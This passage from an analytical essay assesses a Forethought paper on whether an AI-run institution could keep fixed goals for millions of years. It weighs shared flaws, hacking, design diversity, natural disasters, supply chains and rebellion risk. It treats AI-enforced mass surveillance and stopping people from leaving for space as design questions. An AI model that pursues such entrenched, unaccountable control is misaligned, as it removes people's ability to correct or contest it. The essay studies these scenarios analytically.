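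The paper's other option is to block any reasoning that might cause drift. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter to recognise such reasoning. Finnveden suggested being "unreasonably conservative". Most AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Wei Dai objected that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely. He also thought the value lost through lock-in mattered more than whether lock-in was feasible, since a method that wasted 99% of the universe's potential value would not be very attractive.

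I think Wei Dai's objection is the most serious threat to the redundancy argument, at least for an institution that continues to learn.

 A stagnant one would rarely meet a new argument, except perhaps after a disaster, when it would have to improvise.

### Hacking

A hacker could deliberately exploit a flaw that all the copies share. Random faults affect copies separately, but an attack that works on one copy will probably work on every identical copy it can reach. This may be why cybersecurity is Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty about hostile actors.

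The Forethought paper argues that the institution could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people or disloyal AI systems, and could use them for as much surveillance as it needed. It could also keep some copies disconnected from every network, where remote attacks couldn't reach them. But a restored copy would have the same weakness as the one it replaced, so the attacker could strike again unless the institution fixed the flaw first. Disconnected copies therefore protect the stored goals better than the institution's ability to govern.

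Finnveden and colleagues expect accidental computer viruses to be very rare because biological viruses evolve through copying errors, which digital error correction would almost eliminate. AI systems would still diverge as they did different work, but frequent resets would limit this, and supervisors could watch for any bug that seemed to copy itself.

### Different designs, different goals

The obvious remedy for shared flaws is to build several kinds of AI system. Suppose an institution runs two designs, each of which suffers a fatal flaw once in 10,000 years on average, and needs a year to rebuild either one from the other. If the flaws are independent, the institution has about a 98% chance of lasting a million years. If one flaw in a hundred affects both designs, the chance falls to about 36%. I invented these rates to illustrate why the partial independence that Knight and Leveson found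 may not be enough.

Diversity also has a drawback that identical copies avoid. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if different parts of an institution hold their values separately, those values may come to differ slightly and lead to conflict. They lean towards having a central source interpret the goals and checking whether other systems intend to follow it. That creates a single point of failure, so they suggest using several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result.

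The institution could avoid much of the trade-off by varying only the parts that don't contain its goals. It could run the same tested AI at every site but use different chips, operating systems, power supplies and suppliers. That would protect it against most faults like CrowdStrike's without creating rival versions of the constitution. It wouldn't help with Wei Dai's problem, because the flaw he describes is in the AI's reasoning. To protect against that, the institution would need minds that reason differently enough for at least one to reject the bad argument. But the more differently they reason, the harder it is to ensure that they all want the same thing.

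## Whether a global disaster could destroy or weaken an institution run by machines

Even copies with no flaw in common are on the same planet, so a global disaster could affect them all. The Forethought paper covers natural disasters in about a page, starting from Ord's estimate that they pose a risk to humanity of about one in a million per year. An institution would need an annual risk about 100 times lower to have a 99% chance of lasting a million years.

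Ord's figure applies to people, who have existed for about 300,000 years. Their survival is good evidence that natural disasters rarely kill everybody. But we can learn little from it about events that damage electronics but not living things, because electronics didn't exist until very recently.

### Disease, dust and darkness

Pandemics are the clearest case in which machines would be safer than people. But Finnveden and colleagues also assume that an AI civilisation would not need people for anything. Today, people run the power stations and chip factories on which every AI system depends, so an institution that had automated its courts and police but not its power stations could still collapse in a pandemic.

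Asteroid impacts and very large eruptions do most of their worldwide harm by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. The paper argues that machines could get through the dark years on nuclear power, or on electrical or chemical energy stored in advance. Running a 10-megawatt data centre for five years takes about 440 gigawatt-hours, which generators could produce from about 110 million litres of diesel, roughly one oil tanker's cargo. That would keep one site and its AI systems running, but mines, factories and a worldwide police force would need far more. An institution relying on stored fuel might therefore survive but govern very little until the sky cleared.

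Super-eruptions, which eject at least a trillion tonnes of material, are the main worry. In *The Precipice*, Ord attributes nearly all of the natural risk to them and puts the risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million per century. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a super-eruption happens every 17,000 years on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. An earlier paper, *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*, gives a 1% chance of one within the next 460 to 7,200 years, which implies one every 46,000 to 720,000 years.

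On Rougier's central estimate, an institution would have to survive about 60 super-eruptions in a million years. Ord's figure would then imply that about one super-eruption in 60 would end humanity. People with stone tools survived the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 75,000 years ago, with no warning and no stored fuel. Inquirer's *Volcanic 'super-eruptions' more frequent than thought* reports Rougier as saying that Toba's debris "may be roughly comparable" to that of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, though with huge uncertainty. Since those people survived Toba, a prepared institution with reactors probably could too.

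A large enough asteroid would melt the Earth's surface, and no stockpile would help. But the largest to hit in the last 100 million years was the one that killed the dinosaurs, and according to the paper, even its worldwide effects came mainly through the atmosphere. If an impact of that size came once in 100 million years and always destroyed the institution, the institution would still have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, even without any effort to detect and deflect asteroids. The paper's case is stronger for asteroids than for any other natural hazard.

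### Solar storms

The paper's section on natural disasters doesn't discuss solar storms, which may be worse for machines than for people. A storm can include a flare (a burst of light and X-rays), a cloud of magnetised gas thrown off by the Sun, and a shower of fast particles. The gas cloud disturbs Earth's magnetic field. This drives currents through long power lines, which can overheat transformers. The particles mainly threaten satellites.

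The best-known solar storm, the Carrington Event of 1859, gave telegraph operators electric shocks. The United States Geological Survey (USGS, 2025) describes storms of that size as "100-year-type events". It expects the worst effects in the eastern and midwestern United States, where the bedrock leaves power systems more exposed, and thinks disruption could last for days or weeks at worst. The insurance market Lloyd's (2013) projected longer outages, with 20 to 40 million Americans losing power for 16 days to two years. The length would depend largely on the availability of spare transformers, since a new one takes at least five months to arrive.

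A rich institution could stockpile transformers, disconnect vulnerable lines when it saw a solar storm coming, and power its most important sites with on-site generators, avoiding the long lines that pick up current from the storm. With those precautions, a storm like the Carrington Event would cause an interruption at most.

Much larger storms are harder to rule out. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) uses measurements from 1957 to 2014 to argue that the 1859 Carrington storm was about as bad as storms can get. It proposes a limit of about −851 nanotesla on the Dst index, which measures how far a storm weakens the Earth's magnetic field. But *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) puts Carrington at about −1,200 and the 1872 storm at about −1,250, both well past that limit. The 1872 figure is very uncertain, but a limit based on six decades without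 a comparable storm is weak evidence that larger storms can't happen. *Statistical properties of superflares on solar-type stars based on 1-min cadence data* (2015) suggests that ground currents ten times Carrington's would come less than once in a few thousand years. Even at that rate, an institution might face a few hundred such storms in a million years.

The most alarming evidence about solar flares comes from other stars. *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,889 superflares in four years of Kepler space telescope data on 56,450 stars, equivalent to watching one star for about 220,000 years. On stars with temperatures and brightness variations like the Sun's, flares more than ten times as energetic as any from the Sun in the space age occurred about once a century per star.

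It isn't clear that the Sun behaves the same way. Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin (2026), in *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares*, list estimates of how often Sun-like stars produce superflares. These range from once in 130 years to once in 6,000, depending heavily on which stars the researchers counted as Sun-like. *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025) adjusts the Kepler flares for differences between the stars and gets an even higher rate, up to three a century. It concludes that the Sun must flare far less often than those stars, because tree rings and ice cores hold no trace of a superflare.

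Another possible explanation for the missing traces is that superflares rarely come with extreme particle storms, as Vasilyev and colleagues suggest. Tree rings and ice cores record particles rather than light. Simulations of active stars also suggest that strong magnetic fields can trap the gas cloud. A superflare that released mostly light would be much less dangerous to a power grid than its energy suggests, so the once-a-century figure is not a reliable estimate of how often civilisation-wrecking storms occur.

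Tree rings and ice cores show seven extreme particle storms and two possible ones over 15,000 years, or about one every 1,500 years. Ancient societies noticed nothing, because the atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field protect the ground. Today, such a storm could instantly destroy most satellites, except perhaps those in low orbits near the equator, according to the 2026 review by Vasilyev and colleagues. The magnetic field also weakens greatly several times in a million years and stays weak for a few thousand years, long enough for several of these storms to arrive. An institution that expected to last that long would be wise to keep its essential computers underground and avoid depending on satellites.

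### How reliable the defences must be

The more often a type of disaster occurs, the more reliably the institution must survive each one. For each hazard, the last column below gives the highest chance of failure per event that would still leave the institution a 99% chance of lasting a million years if it faced no other hazard.

| Event | Rough frequency | Expected number in a million years | Tolerable chance of failure each time |
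| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrington-class solar storm | Once in 100 years | 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Extreme particle storm | Once in 1,500 years | 670 | 1 in 66,000 |
| Super-eruption | Once in 17,000 years | 60 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Impact as large as the dinosaur-killer | Once in 100 million years | 0.01 | Certain failure |

Common, moderate disasters are therefore a harder test than rare, extreme ones. The paper's main reassurance is that the very worst events are rare, but the institution could also fail because it has a tiny chance of mishandling a disaster that happens every century. Frequent storms would, however, give it practice that it would not get for a super-eruption. After 10,000 years, it would have been through about a hundred storms and could have fixed whatever went wrong in the early ones.

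### Power, chips and factories

An institution's survival also depends on its ability to rebuild after a disaster. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that if technology keeps developing, societies will become so fragile that some shock will almost certainly cause complete collapse. Part of his reasoning is that if a system needs all of its N parts, and each fails independently with probability F, the whole system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F)^N. With 100 parts and a 1% chance of failure each, that probability is about 63%.

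In practice, parts often fail together, which can do more damage than separate failures. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. Production of advanced chips is even more concentrated. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips that depend on them. If a disaster halted production, an institution that relied on today's supply chain could have perfect copies of its AI systems but nothing to run them on once its spare chips wore out.

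But today's supply chain reflects the incentives of individual firms. Manheim explains that firms spend too little on resilience because the most a firm can lose is its own existence, while the rest of the economy bears the wider damage. A dominant institution would bear nearly all the damage, so it would have good reason to pay for protection. It could keep a complete chain from mine to finished chip on every continent, along with some older and simpler factories. Manheim also accepts that the hypothesis fails if resources become so abundant that robustness is easy to afford, and Finnveden and colleagues expect a society with AGI to be extremely rich.

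Another reason societies can't fall back on older technology, according to Manheim, is that they scrap the equipment and lose the skills when experienced workers leave. Stored AI systems would keep the skills but would still need the equipment, and a chip factory is full of machines that themselves contain chips.

Recovery depends on whether the surviving machines can restart a factory before their spare chips wear out. If the chips last 30 years in storage, the institution recovers if restarting takes 10 years, but slowly dies out if it takes 40, even though its goals are intact. The paper gives no figure for how long the chips would last or how long restarting would take. The institution could test whether it would recover by having an isolated site rebuild a factory from its own stores, which would be a better test than counting backups.

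Manheim observes that engineers design systems to tolerate the faults they expect, then cut spare capacity to save money, which leaves the systems exposed to unexpected faults. A very wealthy institution would not need to cut spare capacity, but it could still face faults it had not planned for.

### A disaster with opponents waiting

The paper doesn't consider a disaster that removes some of the institution's power while opponents are ready to act. Its argument about opponents assumes that the institution has overwhelming power, and its argument about disasters assumes that nobody interferes with the recovery.

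The institution could lose most of its AI systems and still have enough to watch everyone. If it had 1,000 loyal AI systems for every person and a disaster destroyed 99% of them, ten per person would remain. The most extreme surveillance described in the paper requires only one per person. But these systems need electricity and a way to communicate, so a blackout could stop them from watching anybody even if nearly all of them were intact.

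Disasters also differ in whom they hurt. A dust-filled sky starves people while machines run on stored energy, so it would probably widen the gap in power, although an institution whose goals included keeping people alive would have to use its reserves to feed them. A severe solar storm narrows the gap, because people can live and organise without electricity for a while, and it might also cut the institution off from its satellites. Storms like the Carrington Event therefore threaten the institution more by giving rebels an opportunity than by causing physical damage, and they are common enough for opponents to prepare for the next one.

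Even a small chance of a successful rebellion would add up. If rebels had a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning after each once-a-century storm, the institution would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. If they had that chance only after super-eruptions, which are rarer, the institution would have a 99.4% chance of lasting that long. Nobody has estimated the real probabilities. The fall of Chinese dynasties after eruptions shows that rebels can exploit a natural shock, though those dynasties were much easier to overthrow.

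Rebels would not have to defeat the institution during a disaster if they could escape into space. Finnveden and colleagues say that the institution may need to stop anyone from leaving for space without permission, because people beyond its reach could build up a rival power. A group that escaped during a long blackout could return centuries later as a serious opponent. The obvious defence is to give surveillance and launch sites their own power supply, so that the institution can still prevent escapes when its factories lose power.

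### Experiments, other stars and aliens

Some accidents could destroy the institution along with everyone who might rebel against it. A footnote in the Forethought paper mentions that physicists might accidentally trigger vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower energy state. The change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including any backups around nearby stars. Finnveden and colleagues think that few experiments carry such risks and that the institution could be exceptionally careful with them without losing much. They doubt that the total risk would be large even without that care. An institution that had given up fundamental physics would avoid the danger altogether.

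The Sun puts a firmer limit on how long an institution could last on Earth. As it ages, it will probably kill all complex life on the planet within one to two billion years and swallow the planet itself in seven to eight billion. To outlast the Earth, an institution would have to move, and the paper says that millions of years are more than enough time to reach other solar systems.

Settling other solar systems would help long before the Sun became a problem, because no eruption, asteroid or solar storm could hit two systems at once. Suppose each settled system loses its institution once in a million years on average, which is Ord's rate for humanity, and a neighbour needs 1,000 years to resettle it. If the losses are independent, two systems would have a 99.8% chance of lasting a million years, but only about a 14% chance of lasting a billion. Three systems would have a 99.7% chance of lasting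 a billion. With even a few settled systems, the institution would no longer need to be 100 times safer than humanity. It would still have to survive on Earth until the settlements could support themselves.

Distance makes it harder for settlements to coordinate, since messages between neighbouring stars take years and settlements in other galaxies might never hear from one another. Finnveden and colleagues propose that every expedition carry the same perfectly preserved rules for settling disagreements if two branches meet again. They also cite Hanson's alternative, in which colonists vary and compete, and the types that spread fastest take over. Which view is right depends on whether the goals stay fixed during the journey. Extra settlements also do not protect against a flaw in reasoning that all the settlers share.

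Alien civilisations are the paper's main exception to its argument, because they might already be as strong as the institution, or stronger, when the two first meet. The outcome would then depend on whether attack or defence is easier in space. If nobody can conquer or destroy occupied territory, each side could keep its order indefinitely. If invasion is feasible, the paper treats the result as unpredictable.

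Modelling suggests that first contact with aliens is probably billions of years away, even if aliens are fairly common. Aliens therefore have little bearing on the claim that an institution could last millions of years, but they matter a great deal to the claim that it could last trillions. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. An institution that ruled all the galaxies still within reach by then would never meet an outsider again.
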